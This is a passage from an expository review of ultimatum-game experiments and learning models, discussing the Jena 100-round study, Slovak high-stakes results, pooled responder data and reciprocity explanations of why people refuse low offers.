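| Israel | 6 | 47–49% | 83–94% |
| Japan | 5.5 and 6 | 13–16% | 28–52% |
| United States | 5 | 9–10% | 45–64% |
| Yugoslavia | 5 | 0–1% | 12–31% |

The most common demand in round 1 was 5 in all four countries. The model puts the countries in the right order and explains how their demands could diverge even if everyone learned in the same way. It fits Japan less well, because proposers there were already demanding more by round 10 and most simulated proposers were not.

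The simulations also moved towards equilibrium in the other two games, but more slowly than people did. In the market game, between almost 40 and over 70 per cent of real offers were at the highest possible prices by round 10, compared with 8 to 38 per cent of simulated offers. In a version of the best-shot game where players knew only their own payoffs, the equilibrium outcome was the most common by round 10. In the simulations, about half of the first players provided nothing by then and fewer than a fifth of the second players responded with four units, so the equilibrium outcome would have occurred in about one game in ten. Real players probably learned faster because they noticed more than their own earnings.

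Because the simulations start from real data, the model explains only how behaviour changes. It assumes that proposers begin by offering about half and that many responders begin by refusing low offers, which are the facts a theory of fairness is meant to explain. Responders' first refusals could come from a dislike of unfair treatment even if all later behaviour came from reinforcement.

### Changing who gains experience

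These models are hard to test in an ordinary experiment because they predict little visible learning by responders. If acceptance barely changes over ten rounds, responders may be learning slowly or may have nothing to learn.

Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues (2003), in *Relative versus Absolute Speed of Adjustment in Strategic Environments*, got around this by varying how much experience proposers and responders got. In the two-offer game, if proposers learn five times as fast as responders, fair offers would win from an even start. But if responders play two rounds for every round a proposer plays, the proposers' advantage drops to 2.5 times, which is too small. Responders would keep receiving low offers while they learned to accept them, and fair offers would die out.

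Cooper and colleagues observed responders learning as the models predict, and they describe this as the first such observation. Their result is the best direct support for the idea that the relative speed of learning matters, because they changed the speed themselves instead of inferring it from the outcome. But responders who meet many low offers may accept more of them for reasons other than learning that rejection loses them money, such as a change in what they consider normal.

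### Objections to the models

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, object to how Gale and colleagues model mistakes. In that model, a confused responder picks any threshold from 1 to 40 with equal probability. If the responder's threshold was 3, 37 of the 40 picks are higher and two are lower. Mistakes therefore raise thresholds on average, and Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that this effect, more than the difference in what refusals cost, keeps offers above the minimum.

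They replaced these mistakes with small steps up or down from the current threshold, with both directions equally likely except near the ends of the scale. Offers still stayed above the minimum, but only with far more noise. Their example of the new version uses a noise rate of 75 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in their example of the original model. They also found that when mistakes are rare, the original model has several stable outcomes with different offers, which Gale and colleagues had overlooked.

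Akdeniz and van Veelen's more damaging objection concerns the responders' thresholds. If refusing never pays and responders refuse only by mistake, then the higher a threshold is, the rarer it should be. Laboratory experiments do not show this pattern. The objection applies to any model in which refusals are only mistakes that learning has not yet removed, whatever the source of the noise.

Van Schoor (2025), in *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game*, rebuilt the model of Gale and colleagues from individuals who imitate their more successful peers, to see what its equations imply about individual people. This version gave their result only if the learning and error rates of proposers and responders differed by an unreasonable amount. Akdeniz and van Veelen are more sympathetic to the idea of a difference, since someone with little at stake has less incentive to hold on to what they have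 learned. The dispute is about how large the difference is, and the 2003 experiment doesn't settle it.

Van Schoor also found that the result does not hold under random shocks in finite populations. The game over 40 shows why. A proposer who offers 9 keeps 31, and one who offers 8 keeps 32 if the responder accepts, so 9 is the better offer only if more than 1 in 32 responders would refuse 8. With 100 responders, that means at least four people. In an infinite population the share can stay just above this limit forever, but in a finite one, one or two people changing their minds can push it below.

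Mistakes alone would not keep the share that high, because they spread responders evenly over 40 thresholds, so each threshold gets only 1 in 40 responders. Van Schoor shows that learning makes up the difference. Confused responders who demand more than 9 earn almost nothing, so they soon abandon those thresholds, and some move to 9.

Van Schoor concludes that these models can explain why near-equal splits last for a long time, but not how they arose among people who did not already practise them. Like Akdeniz and van Veelen, van Schoor thinks a full explanation needs some way for responders to benefit from refusing. One candidate is reputation, since a responder known to refuse low offers will receive better ones. Subjects cannot build such a reputation in anonymous experiments, but they may keep a habit they formed where reputation mattered.

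### What should happen to responders

In all of these models, the responders are the ones with limited rationality, so the explanation depends on how they behave as they gain experience.

If the learning account is right, responders should accept low offers more often with practice. The rise should be slow and occur mainly among responders who receive low offers, since the others cannot learn what refusing costs. If responders instead have a fixed dislike of unfair offers, there should be no such rise. In Cooper and Dutcher's pooled data, responders accept low offers less often as they gain experience. This is difficult to explain with the learning models, because refusing never earns a responder more than accepting would have. Random drift could cause such a fall where low offers are very rare, but not among responders who keep receiving them.

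## Does repeated play with changing partners converge to equal splits?

Repeated play with changing partners sometimes converges to equal splits. In a German experiment with 100 rounds, offers and demands settled at half the pie. In Israeli sessions of 50 or 70 rounds, offers settled at about 40 per cent, and in a Slovak experiment with larger stakes, offers fell over ten rounds. The German result matters most here because Capraro uses it as evidence against the bounded-rationality explanation.

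If practice removes mistakes, offers that stay at half or rise to it probably reflect a learned norm about what people should offer.

But practice lowers offers only if lower offers earn more, and they earn less when responders demand half. Even when lower offers earn more, proposers may not notice, as in Trento.

### A hundred rounds in Jena

Avrahami and colleagues recruited 128 students in Jena. All had taken part in at least one ultimatum experiment before, because the experimenters could not find enough inexperienced people in their subject pool. The students formed 16 groups of eight, each with four proposers and four responders, and everyone kept the same role and group for 100 rounds. In each round the computer randomly paired proposers and responders within the group.

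The pie was 10 points, worth 40 cents. The proposer chose an offer from 0 to 10 while the responder, without seeing it, chose the lowest offer they would accept. Afterwards both players saw the offer, the threshold and the two payoffs. In half the groups they also saw the median offer and median threshold of the other three pairs, and how many of those pairs had agreed.

| | Feedback on own pair | Feedback on own pair and group |
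|---|---|---|
| Average offer | 4.94 | 4.99 |
| Average demand | 4.72 | 4.87 |
| Average offer, without players who always chose 5 | 4.91 | 4.97 |
| Average demand, without players who always chose 5 | 4.59 | 4.81 |
| Players who always chose 5, out of 64 | 23 | 25 |

Over all groups and rounds, offers averaged 4.97 points and demands about 4.80. Feedback on the group made no significant difference to either. Players earned about 4.84 points a round, compared with the 5 they would have averaged if every pair had agreed, so only about 3 per cent of games ended in a refusal.

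Equal sharing started at about 60 per cent and kept growing for roughly the first 50 rounds, five times as many as most ultimatum experiments last. Güth and Kocher nevertheless call the convergence "very quick", perhaps because average offers were close to half throughout. The players were not beginners, so the experiment can't show how people new to the game change their offers.

In the last few rounds equal sharing dropped sharply, mainly because responders lowered their demands. Few proposers lowered their offers.

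### Regret and the next offer

Avrahami and colleagues explain round-to-round changes by regret. Their model builds on learning direction theory, in which players move towards what would have been the better choice last time. The direction learner simulated for the Trento experiment always moved by one slice, but in their model a larger regret has a stronger effect.

A proposer whose offer is rejected regrets losing the money a sufficient offer would have brought, while one who offers more than the responder's threshold regrets the excess. A responder who rejects an offer regrets losing it. A responder whose threshold was below the offer loses no money but may regret having shown a willingness to settle for less, a feeling Avrahami and colleagues call reputational regret.

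| Offer | Threshold | Result | Proposer's regret over money | Responder's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | No deal | 5, so offer more | 4, so demand less |
| 5 | 3 | Deal | 2, so offer less | No money lost, but demand more for the sake of reputation |
| 5 | 5 | Deal | None | None |
| 2 | 3 | No deal | 7, so offer more | 2, so demand less |

The last row shows why refusals can push play towards half even if no one cares about fairness. When an offer x is below the responder's threshold t, the proposer regrets 10 − t and the responder regrets x. The proposer has the larger regret, and so adjusts more, whenever x + t is below 10. The gap therefore closes mainly because the proposer offers more when both numbers are low, and mainly because the responder lowers the threshold when both are high.

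These pushes do not always lead to equal splits. If everyone in a group offered 3 and demanded 3, no one would feel regret and the group would stay there. The outcome therefore depends on where players start, and in Jena most started at half.

The regret model predicted proposers' choices better than responders'. The correlation between regret and a player's next change in choice was 0.52 or 0.53 for proposers, depending on the feedback, and 0.28 or 0.27 for responders. In the 2010 version of the study, Avrahami and colleagues instead used regressions, in which regret explained 32.5 per cent of the variation in proposers' changes and 15 per cent in responders'. In the groups with extra feedback, regret calculated against the group's median choices predicted changes about as well as regret over the player's own last game.

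All of these figures leave out the 48 players who chose 5 in every round. They may also overstate the role of regret. Suppose a proposer who normally offers 5 tries 4 once, is refused and goes back to 5. The model counts this as a reaction to regret, but the proposer may just have returned to a habit.

To the extent that the model is right, it describes proposers who want money. A proposer's regret over money is the difference between what the best offer would have earned against that responder and what the actual offer earned, so the offer with the smallest average regret is also the one with the highest average earnings. If responders demand either 4 or 5, for example, offering 5 is better by both measures once more than one responder in six demands 5. A proposer guided by regret can therefore come to offer half without calculating anything or valuing equality.

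### What a lower offer would have earned

The averages from Jena imply that offers below 5 would have earned far less than equal splits. According to Avrahami and colleagues, thresholds were practically never above 5. If none were, an average threshold of 4.79 means that at most 21 per cent were below 5, because each of those was at least one point lower. An offer of 4 would then have succeeded at most 21 per cent of the time and earned at most 0.21 × 6 = 1.26 points on average, against 5 for an equal split. An offer of 3 would have earned at most about 0.7.

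Some groups may have been more lenient than average, and demands were lower in the early rounds. But even if only 60 per cent of responders demanded half at the start, proposers who offered 4 could have earned at most 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 on average.

A selfish proposer in Jena therefore had good reason to offer half. We can't infer from the convergence of offers that proposers cared about fairness or that they reasoned badly, because a selfish proposer who predicted the responders perfectly would have made the same offer.

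The responders' behavior is harder to explain. Once proposers offer 5, a threshold of 5 earns a responder as much as a threshold of 1, and 1 is safer in case a proposer offers less. Yet demands rose along with offers. Learning from earnings alone would not produce this rise, because in a model like Roth and Erev's, an accepted offer of 5 reinforces every threshold up to 5 equally. Responders must have had some other reason to demand more, such as a norm or a wish to look tough.

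### Were the responders protecting a reputation?

Experimenters use changing partners to remove the motive for building a reputation, but the Jena groups were small enough to restore much of it. With four possible partners and 100 rounds, each proposer and responder pair met about 25 times. Players read in the instructions that they would stay with the same seven people. The result screen did not identify the partner, but a responder who changed one proposer's behaviour was bound to benefit from it later.

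Suppose a responder refuses an offer of 4, and the proposer offers 5 from then on. The responder loses 4 points by refusing, then gains 1 point each time they meet this proposer. They meet about once every four rounds, so the responder recovers the loss after about 16 rounds. The other three responders also gain from the higher offers without having lost anything, so the four responders together recover the loss after only four rounds.

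With ten rounds and ten possible partners, a responder would expect to meet each proposer about once, so refusing an offer would rarely be profitable. A selfish person might therefore refuse low offers in Jena and accept them in an ordinary experiment.

The benefits to other responders also create a free-rider problem, since each responder would prefer that someone else refuse. Avrahami and colleagues point out that reputation works in such a group only if people in the same role feel some solidarity. A little evidence of such solidarity comes from the Yes-No game, described by Güth and Kocher, in which responders accept or refuse without learning the offer. A selfish responder has no reason to refuse in a single game, and in the first laboratory study responders behaved as the theory predicts. In a later study with two possible pie sizes, a few refused, and most of them seem to have done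 so because they thought responders should sometimes punish to keep proposers from going too far.

Responders in Jena could also show toughness without losing money, because proposers saw the responder's threshold even when they reached agreement. A responder who faced an offer of 5 could send a warning by demanding 5 and still receive the 5. In experiments where the proposer learns only whether the responder accepted, a responder can send that warning only by rejecting an offer and losing the money.

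The drop in demands at the end fits this account. In the last round, a threshold of 5 no longer works as a warning, and it still risks losing a low offer. Avrahami and colleagues conclude in their 2010 version that players had been imitating people who want equality, and showed their greed only when no future dealings were at risk. On this reading, responders understood what a refusal costs and refused as part of a strategy.

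The support for this reading is mixed. Avrahami and colleagues expected reputation to matter more in the groups with extra feedback, where each player's threshold could influence the medians that others saw. But demands fell more in the groups without it. They also conclude that reputation should have been "quite weak" with random partners, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the final rounds.

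The end effect doesn't prove selfishness either. A responder who sincerely believes in equal splits may refuse low offers to teach proposers to behave better, then accept less in the last round because there is nobody left to teach. 21 of the 64 responders demanded 5 in every round, including the last. Reputation can't explain their final choice, but a belief that half is right can, and so can a habit formed by choosing the same number a hundred times for small sums.

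Few proposers took advantage of the change, but this need not mean they failed to think ahead, because offering slightly less would have earned them less than the equal split. About a third of responders still demanded 5, so at most 67 per cent could have accepted an offer of 4 or 3. Average earnings would therefore have been at most 4.0 from offering 4 and 4.7 from offering 3. A proposer could have beaten the equal split only by offering 2 or less, and only if almost all of the other responders accepted.

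### Equal splits as an equilibrium of the long game

Güth and Kocher contrast the Jena result with backward induction, but the design weakens this contrast. Responders set their thresholds without seeing the offer, as in Benndorf and colleagues' experiment, so there was no later stage in which subgame perfection could rule out a high threshold.

Offering 5 and demanding 5 is a Nash equilibrium of this simultaneous game. Playing a Nash equilibrium of a simultaneous game in every round, regardless of what has happened before, is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole series. Selfish and perfectly rational players could therefore split equally for 100 rounds.

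Avrahami and colleagues mention folk theorems, which show that many outcomes can be equilibria when players repeat a game. These theorems usually concern games with no fixed end, but some cover games with a known last round, provided the game has several equilibria when played once. Players can then reward or punish each other by choosing which equilibrium to play later. Avrahami and colleagues therefore concede that their argument, which treats equal sharing as cooperation that breaks down at the end, is not very stringent.

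A stricter standard does count against high demands in the last round. As in a single game, a threshold of 1 is never worse there than a threshold of 5 and is sometimes better. This argument doesn't apply to earlier rounds, because proposers see the threshold and may react to it. Demands dropped in the last round, which is hard to explain if responders had learned to demand half as a fixed rule.

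### When experience lowers offers

Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, report the Slovak experiment described earlier. They ran it in 1994 with pies of 60, 300 and 1,500 crowns. They put the largest pie at about 62.5 hours' wages, far less than the three months' wages that Cooper and Kagel give. Each subject played ten games in a fixed role against different anonymous opponents and learned only the results of their own games. There were 24 pairs with the smallest pie, 33 with the middle one and 25 with the largest.

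The size of the pie made no detectable difference in the first round. Average offers were 45, 46 and 42 per cent of the pie, from the smallest pie to the largest, and responders refused 3 of 14, 1 of 20 and 4 of 15 offers below half. Over all ten rounds, however, responders refused a given share less often when the pie was larger.

Earlier experimenters had found no such effect, probably because they had too few observations. Slonim and Roth generated 500 artificial data sets that contained the effect. When they used only the first round of each set, they detected it less than one time in twenty. With all ten rounds, they always detected the difference between the smallest pie and the largest.

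Proposers then adjusted their offers to the responders' behaviour. With the smallest pie, offers showed no consistent trend over the ten rounds. With the middle pie, they fell significantly more than with the smallest. With the largest pie, proposers who began by offering at least 35 per cent lowered their offers, while the few who began below that raised theirs. The average offer therefore changed little, even though both groups were learning.

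The refusal rates explain why. The table shows the average percentage of the pie that proposers would have earned by making offers in the middle of each range. Responders almost always accepted an equal split.

| Offer (% of pie) | Pie of 60 crowns | Pie of 300 crowns | Pie of 1,500 crowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 39.5 | 37 | 57 | 63 |
| 40 to 44.5 | 44 | 51 | 55 |
| 45 to 49.5 | 48 | 50 | 53 |
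| 50 | almost 50 | almost 50 | almost 50 |

With the smallest pie, offering half earned proposers the most among these offers, so they had no reason to learn to offer something else. With the larger pies, lower offers earned more. The top row is based on only 27, 31 and 13 offers, so its figures are rough, but the other rows show the same pattern.

Slonim and Roth also simulated the experiment with Roth and Erev's reinforcement model. They ran 5,000 simulations for each pie size, taking the starting tendencies from the first two rounds of real play. Simulated offers moved in the same directions as the real ones, but more slowly. When they paired simulated proposers with responders from another pie size, proposers from every pie size learned to offer less to responders from the larger pies and more to responders from the smallest.

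These results contradict the idea that practice with new partners reinforces the equal split. But they don't fit backward induction well either, because offers fell only a little and responders still refused substantial sums. With the largest pie, responders refused 9 of 16 offers between 20 and 24.5 per cent. Three of the 22 responders who received an offer of 40 per cent refused it once, giving up 600 crowns, or about 25 hours' wages by the same measure.

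There was a hint of an end effect here too, since refusals were significantly less common in the tenth round than in the other nine (p = 0.019). Reputation could hardly explain this, because opponents changed every game. Slonim and Roth suggest the difference may be noise. They tested each of the ten rounds separately, and if refusal rates did not really differ between rounds, at least one of ten independent tests would give a p-value that low about one time in six.

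### What players expect of one another

A selfish proposer who reasons well may still offer half because of uncertainty about what the responder will accept. If so, offers should fall towards the minimum when proposers get information that leads them to expect lenient responders, and stay high when it leads them to expect strict ones.

In Jena, players in half of the groups saw what the rest of their group was doing, and most of those other members were offering and demanding 5. Offers and demands were slightly closer to half in these groups, but not significantly. Avrahami and colleagues suggest that the extra information let players recognise sooner what others would accept.

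Their two versions differ on whether more information also reduced conflict. In 2010 they thought groups with more information started with fewer refusals, but in 2013 they judged the starting rates very similar. Either way, knowing what others did gave nobody a reason to offer less, because others were not accepting less.

In Winter and Zamir's experiment in Jerusalem, programs that accepted low offers led human proposers to offer less. According to Zamir, in the session with 20 people and the most lenient programs, the most common offer was 50 points out of 100 in the first ten rounds and 20 in the last ten. These proposers played 50 or more rounds with changing partners, and their offers moved far from an equal split.

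The sessions without programs show where offers settle when people play only each other. In a session with 12 people, the average offer barely changed between the first ten rounds and the last ten, from 39 to 40 points. But the standard deviation, a measure of how much offers vary, fell from 13.4 to 2.8, and the most common offer moved from 50 to 40. In a session with 20 people, the standard deviation fell from 8.3 to 4.2 and the most common offer stayed at 40.

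These players converged on offers of 40 per cent, not equal splits. This matches the Israeli result in the four-country study of 1991. Offers in that study were similar across countries at first but diverged with practice. If players everywhere learned a norm of equality through experience, offers should have become more similar across countries.

Each group could still learn its own norm. But the money-maximising offer can also vary between groups, because it depends on what the responders in each group will accept. If offers converge to 40 per cent in one place and 50 per cent in another, the averages alone can't show whether proposers are following local norms or maximising their earnings.

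### Why the experiments end in different places

The Jena and Slovak experiments differ in several features that could each have affected the outcome.

| | Jena | Slovak Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 100 | 10 |
| Partners | The same four, about 25 times each | A different one each round |
| Responder's choice | Threshold, before seeing the offer | Accept or refuse an actual offer |
| What the proposer learns | The exact threshold | Accepted or refused |
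| Pie | 40 cents | 2.5 to 62.5 hours' wages |
| Earlier experience | At least one ultimatum experiment | No such requirement |
| Offers | Rose slightly to half | Flat with the smallest pie, lower with practice where responders were more lenient |

The cost of refusing is probably an important difference. A Jena responder who turned down 4 points lost 16 cents. In the Slovak experiment, the same share of the largest pie was worth about 25 hours' wages. Jena responders also had more to gain from refusing, since a refusal could influence later offers.

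Blind thresholds may also have raised demands. A responder who rejects an offer of 4 points gives up those points, but one who sets a threshold of 5 before seeing the offer may lose nothing. Avrahami and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may put people in a "cold" state, in which they only imagine how an unfair offer would feel. They could then demand less than they would in anger, so it is unclear which way the procedure biases the results.

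Seeing the exact threshold should speed up learning. A proposer in the Slovak experiment whose offer of 45 per cent was accepted could not tell whether 35 per cent would have been too, but a proposer in Jena could tell at once. The Jena proposers learned to offer half because most responders demanded it. If most responders had set thresholds of 2, proposers could easily have learned from the same feedback to offer less.

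Nobody has varied all of these features one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed. Comparisons within a single experiment give cleaner evidence. Slonim and Roth changed only the size of the pie. Winter and Zamir added computer programs in both roles, though the human proposers met only responders. In both experiments, proposers who faced more lenient responders moved their offers away from half as they gained experience.

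## Do responders learn to accept low offers?

Proposers in the Slovak and Jerusalem experiments offered less when they met more lenient responders. If refusing money is an error, responders should become more lenient as they gain experience or take time to think. Proposers would then lose their main selfish reason to offer nearly half.

In the earlier invented example, offering 4 out of 10 earns the proposer 5.1 on average and offering 3 earns 4.2. If practice raised the acceptance rate for 3 from 0.6 to 0.75 and left the rate for 4 unchanged, offering 3 would earn 5.25 and become the better choice.

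### Seven experiments pooled

Cooper and Dutcher looked for this kind of change in data from seven earlier papers, including the four-country study of 1991 and Slonim and Roth's Slovak experiment. Cooper and Kagel explain that Cooper and Dutcher used only standard games of at least ten rounds. Responders answered an actual offer instead of stating a threshold, partners changed at random, and experimenters assigned roles by chance and provided the money. These conditions exclude the Jena experiment and the rank tournament, where responders set thresholds in advance.

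With experience, responders accepted offers above roughly 20 per cent of the pie more often and offers below that less often. Both changes were significant at the 1 per cent level in regressions that allowed for differences between sessions and individuals. Responders' behaviour stopped changing after about ten rounds. The changes were small, so single experiments had usually missed them.

The larger the previous offer, the less likely a responder was to accept the current one. For example, responders were less likely to accept 3 coins out of 10 after an offer of 5 than after an offer of 2. Since partners changed, responders were usually judging one proposer's offer against another's.

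The table shows how many offers of each size responders received in the first ten rounds.

| Offer (% of pie) | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 638 | 537 |
| 40 to under 50 | 748 | 839 |
| 30 to under 40 | 310 | 376 |
| 20 to under 30 | 142 | 123 |
| 10 to under 20 | 71 | 42 |
| Under 10 | 26 | 14 |

Only 153 of the 3,866 offers, or 4 per cent, were below 20 per cent of the pie. The totals imply about 387 responders, so at least six in ten never received such an offer in these rounds. There were 97 of these low offers in the early rounds and 56 in the later ones. If the probability of acceptance were 30 per cent throughout, the two observed rates would differ by more than 15 percentage points about one time in twenty by chance. The regressions are more precise because they use all the data, including later rounds, but the direction of the change for low offers is still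 better established than its size.

Proposers' offers changed too. The share of offers at half or more fell from 33 to 28 per cent, the share below 20 per cent of the sum fell from 5 to 3 per cent, and the share between 30 and 50 per cent of the sum rose from 55 to 63 per cent. Proposers who want money would make these changes if responders were growing more willing to accept moderate offers and less willing to accept tiny ones. Experience thus gave proposers a reason to offer slightly less than half, but not to approach the minimum.

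### Why reciprocity fits best

Cooper and Dutcher compared their results with the predictions of fixed preferences over payoffs, adaptive learning and reciprocity.

| | Large offers, with experience | Small offers, with experience | An offer that follows a generous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preferences over payoffs | No change | No change | No effect |
| Adaptive learning | Accepted more | Accepted more, slowly | Accepted slightly less |
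| Reciprocity, with expectations that change | Can be accepted more | Can be accepted less | Accepted less |
| Observed | Accepted more | Accepted less | Accepted less |

Fixed preferences fail because responders changed at all, and adaptive learning fails on small offers because refusing them never pays.

Reciprocity can explain the whole pattern if responders judge an offer against what proposers usually offer. Cooper and Dutcher extended a model by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in this way. Suppose that refusing is worth one coin to a responder for every coin by which the offer falls short of the expected one. A responder who expects 5 coins and is offered 2 would gain 3 by refusing and 2 by accepting, so they refuse. A responder who expects 3 would gain only 1 by refusing the same offer, so they accept it. A generous offer raises the responder's expectation, which makes the next low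 offer look worse.

This doesn't yet explain why acceptance rose for some offers and fell for others. Cooper and Kagel suggest that responders are learning a norm about what is acceptable, and that their first guesses are right on average but differ from person to person. For example, responders might start with minimum acceptable offers of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with a fifth of them at each. If experience narrows these to 2, 3 and 4, with a third at each, the average stays at 3, but acceptance of an offer of 4 rises from 80 to 100 per cent and acceptance of an offer of 1 falls from 20 per cent to zero.

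Carelessness among new responders is a simpler explanation that could produce the same averages. They may sometimes refuse a few good offers by mistake and accept a few bad ones that they would rather refuse. Practice would remove both mistakes, so responders would accept low offers less often as they gained experience. Carelessness does not explain the effect of the previous offer, though.

The effect of the previous offer is weaker evidence against adaptive learning than the fall in acceptance of small offers, because a learning model can also produce that effect. In Roth and Erev's model, a responder whose propensities add up to 10 might have a 20 per cent chance of using a threshold of 1 or 2 and an 80 per cent chance of using 3, 4 or 5. An offer of 2 reinforces only the low thresholds and raises the average chance of accepting 2 next time to 22.7 per cent. The responder accepts an offer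 of 5 whatever the threshold, and the average chance of accepting 2 next time stays at 20 per cent.

A different game shows more dramatically that practice can move people away from the choice that earns them the most. David Cooper and Carol Stockman (2002), whose experiment Cooper and Kagel describe, had three players decide in turn whether to pay towards a public good worth 18 tokens to each. The good required two contributors, and nobody got their contribution back. In one version the costs were 1, 3 and 16 tokens in order of play. If only the first player had paid, the third could either pay and end up with 2 tokens, while the first got 17 and the second 18, or refuse and earn nothing.

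Like an ultimatum responder, this third player faces no uncertainty about what others will do and does best by accepting a lopsided result. With experience, third players in this version contributed much less often. Cooper and Stockman reproduced the result with a hybrid model in which players learn from experience but care about fairness as well as money. Cooper and Kagel note that the same hybrid fits the pooled ultimatum data, and that little evidence so far distinguishes it from models in which people learn a norm.

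### When low offers are common

Responders have little chance to learn to accept low offers if they rarely receive them, so John List and Todd Cherry (2000) designed an experiment to produce more low offers. They ran a variant of Slonim and Roth's high-stakes game in which proposers earned the right to propose. As a result, 28 per cent of offers were below a quarter of the pie, compared with at most 11 per cent in the pooled data.

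List and Cherry found that responders refused offers of a given size less often as they gained experience, but only when enough money was at stake. Slonim and Roth had found that responders refused about equally often in every round. List and Cherry think their design could detect a subtle change because it generated so many low offers.

The same process may explain both List and Cherry's result and Cooper and Dutcher's, though they look like opposites. In the experiments that Cooper and Dutcher pooled, proposers rarely made low offers, and even less often in later rounds, so responders learned to see 40 per cent as normal and 10 per cent as an insult. In List and Cherry's experiment, low offers were common enough for responders to get used to them. Responders who judge offers against their expectations should become stricter in the pooled experiments and more lenient in List and Cherry's.

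Cooper and colleagues' experiment, in which responders played twice as often as proposers, supports this reading. Subjects could not tell whether they were in one of these sessions or an ordinary one. Responders rejected offers less often in the sessions with extra practice, and those who had received many low offers became more likely to accept them. The difference between the two kinds of session did not widen over time. Cooper and Kagel call the effect moderate and note that it is visible only with statistical analysis.

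These results also fit adaptive learning, since responders who receive more low offers have more chances to learn how much money they lose by refusing. To separate the explanations, we would need to change responders' expectations without changing their past earnings, for example by showing them other people's offers before they play.

Proposers in List and Cherry's experiment earned their role, which further complicates the comparison. A proposer who has earned the position may seem entitled to a larger share, and responders may need a few rounds to accept that. Cooper and Dutcher excluded such designs from their pool, so the two results don't contradict each other about the standard game.

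The timing of the fall in List and Cherry's refusals is hard to explain by either learning or changing expectations. Both should have their greatest effect early, but most of the fall came in the last few rounds. Cooper and Kagel think this looks more like reputation, with responders refusing low offers while they can still benefit in later rounds and giving in near the end. Jena responders' demands also dropped at the end of play, although they were much more likely to meet the same proposer again.

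Behaviour may become more selfish over longer periods. Cooper and Kagel mention a study by Jeannette Brosig and others in which people played ultimatum and dictator games repeatedly over three months, and their choices moved towards those that earned them the most money. A ten-round experiment in a single sitting would be too short to show such a slow change.

### Refusing less when it costs more

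Responders accept low offers when the sums are large enough. In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues varied the stakes by a factor of a thousand and worded the proposers' instructions to encourage low offers. According to Cooper and Kagel, more than three-quarters of proposers offered less than 20 per cent of the largest pie, and responders refused only 1 of 24 offers.

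The same tendency appears in the Slovak data when we look only at the lower offers. Of offers worth 40 per cent of the pie or less, responders refused 40 per cent when the pie was smallest and 17 per cent when it was largest.

A drop in refusals at high stakes would not show that refusals at low stakes were careless errors. People who enjoy punishing an unkind proposer would also do less of it when it costs more, just as they buy less of anything when the price goes up. Several leading models of social preferences predict that refusals will nearly vanish at very high stakes, because even a small share is then a lot of money.

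### Do refusals depend on what they do to the proposer?

A better test of the learning explanation varies how a refusal affects the proposer while keeping its cost to the responder the same. *Adaptive Learning versus Punishment in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Abbink, Bolton and Sadrieh, 2001) used small ultimatum games of this kind.

According to Cooper and Kagel, the experimenters randomly drew the amount the proposer would get if the responder refused an uneven split, and kept it fixed for the whole session. Responders knew this amount, but proposers knew only which amounts were possible, so they had no reason to start with different offers in different sessions.

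Suppose, with invented numbers, that the uneven split gives the proposer 8 coins and the responder 2. Refusing costs the responder 2 coins in every session, but it leaves the proposer with nothing in one session and 6 coins in another. A responder who learns only from their own earnings should behave the same way in both. A responder who wants to punish has more reason to refuse in the first session, where refusing takes 8 coins from the proposer instead of 2.

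Responders' behaviour varied with what the proposer would keep. Abbink and colleagues conclude that punishment can explain patterns in their data that learning alone cannot. Players also started out differently in different versions of the game, and these differences carried over into later play. Cooper and Kagel report that learning models fit these data poorly when players' starting tendencies must be the same in every version, and not especially well even when they can differ.

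The experiment provides less evidence about which social motive responders have. In the invented session where a refused proposer keeps 6 coins, the responder ends up 6 coins behind whether they accept or refuse. A responder who dislikes being behind therefore gains nothing by refusing and should accept, as should one who wants to punish. The data do rule out the possibility that responders pay attention only to their own money.

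A Japanese replication, *最終提案ゲームにおける適応的学習と懲罰* ("Adaptive learning and punishment in the ultimatum game"), supported the main results, with some differences.

The pooled data and the experiments with many low offers show that responders do change, but Abbink and colleagues show that learning about one's own earnings can't be the whole explanation. Both findings can hold if responders are partly learning what to expect from other people.

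### Time to think

Reflection might correct an error that experience doesn't. A responder who feels insulted may immediately refuse 2 coins but, after thinking it over, prefer to have them.

Calvillo and Burgeno (2015) review the evidence in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2011) found that responders were more likely to accept unfair offers after a ten-minute delay than when they answered immediately. Dominique Cappelletti, Werner Güth and Matteo Ploner (2011) found that responders under time pressure refused unfair offers more often than those without a deadline. Other experimenters have found more refusals among people who were short of sleep, drunk, or tired from a task meant to use up their self-control. These results suggest that the urge to refuse comes quickly and takes some effort to resist.

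Calvillo and Burgeno tested the idea by comparing people. They used a cognitive reflection test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In their first study, 184 Californian students each received the same offer of $2 out of $10, supposedly from another participant, and 54 per cent accepted. Those who accepted had solved an average of 1.16 of seven test questions, compared with 0.76 for those who refused. The correlation between accepting and the test score was 0.15. People's own descriptions of how analytical or intuitive they were did not predict whether they accepted.

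In the second study, 306 other students answered 20 offers each and took a 17-question test. The correlation between the test score and the share of offers accepted was 0.14, so test scores account for about 2 per cent of the differences between responders in how many offers they accepted.

The second study also raises a doubt about why the correlation exists. If reflection helps people restrain their anger at unfair offers, it should matter a lot when the offer is $1 and hardly at all when it is $5. Calvillo and Burgeno expected this, but students with high scores accepted offers of every size somewhat more often, and the relationship did not vary significantly with offer size. Perhaps these students cared more about the money or read the instructions more carefully. Both studies were online, students took part for course credit, and only a randomly chosen few were paid for their decisions,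 so some refusals may have cost nothing.

Other findings point the opposite way. Calvillo and Burgeno cite work in which people who accepted and people who refused did not differ significantly in intelligence, attention or working memory. They also cite work in which people who took longer to decide refused more often. Daria Knoch and others used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a part of the brain that helps people control their impulses. Responders then accepted more unfair offers, so the impulse they normally had to control may have been the wish for money.

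*Perceived relative social status and cognitive load influence acceptance of unfair offers* reports a similar complication. Responders who had to count tones while they played were more likely to accept an unfair offer from a proposer they believed had high social status. Counting made no difference when they believed the proposer had low status. If refusing were always the quick response and accepting the thoughtful one, counting should have made people refuse more in both cases.

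### A mistake, or anger that cools?

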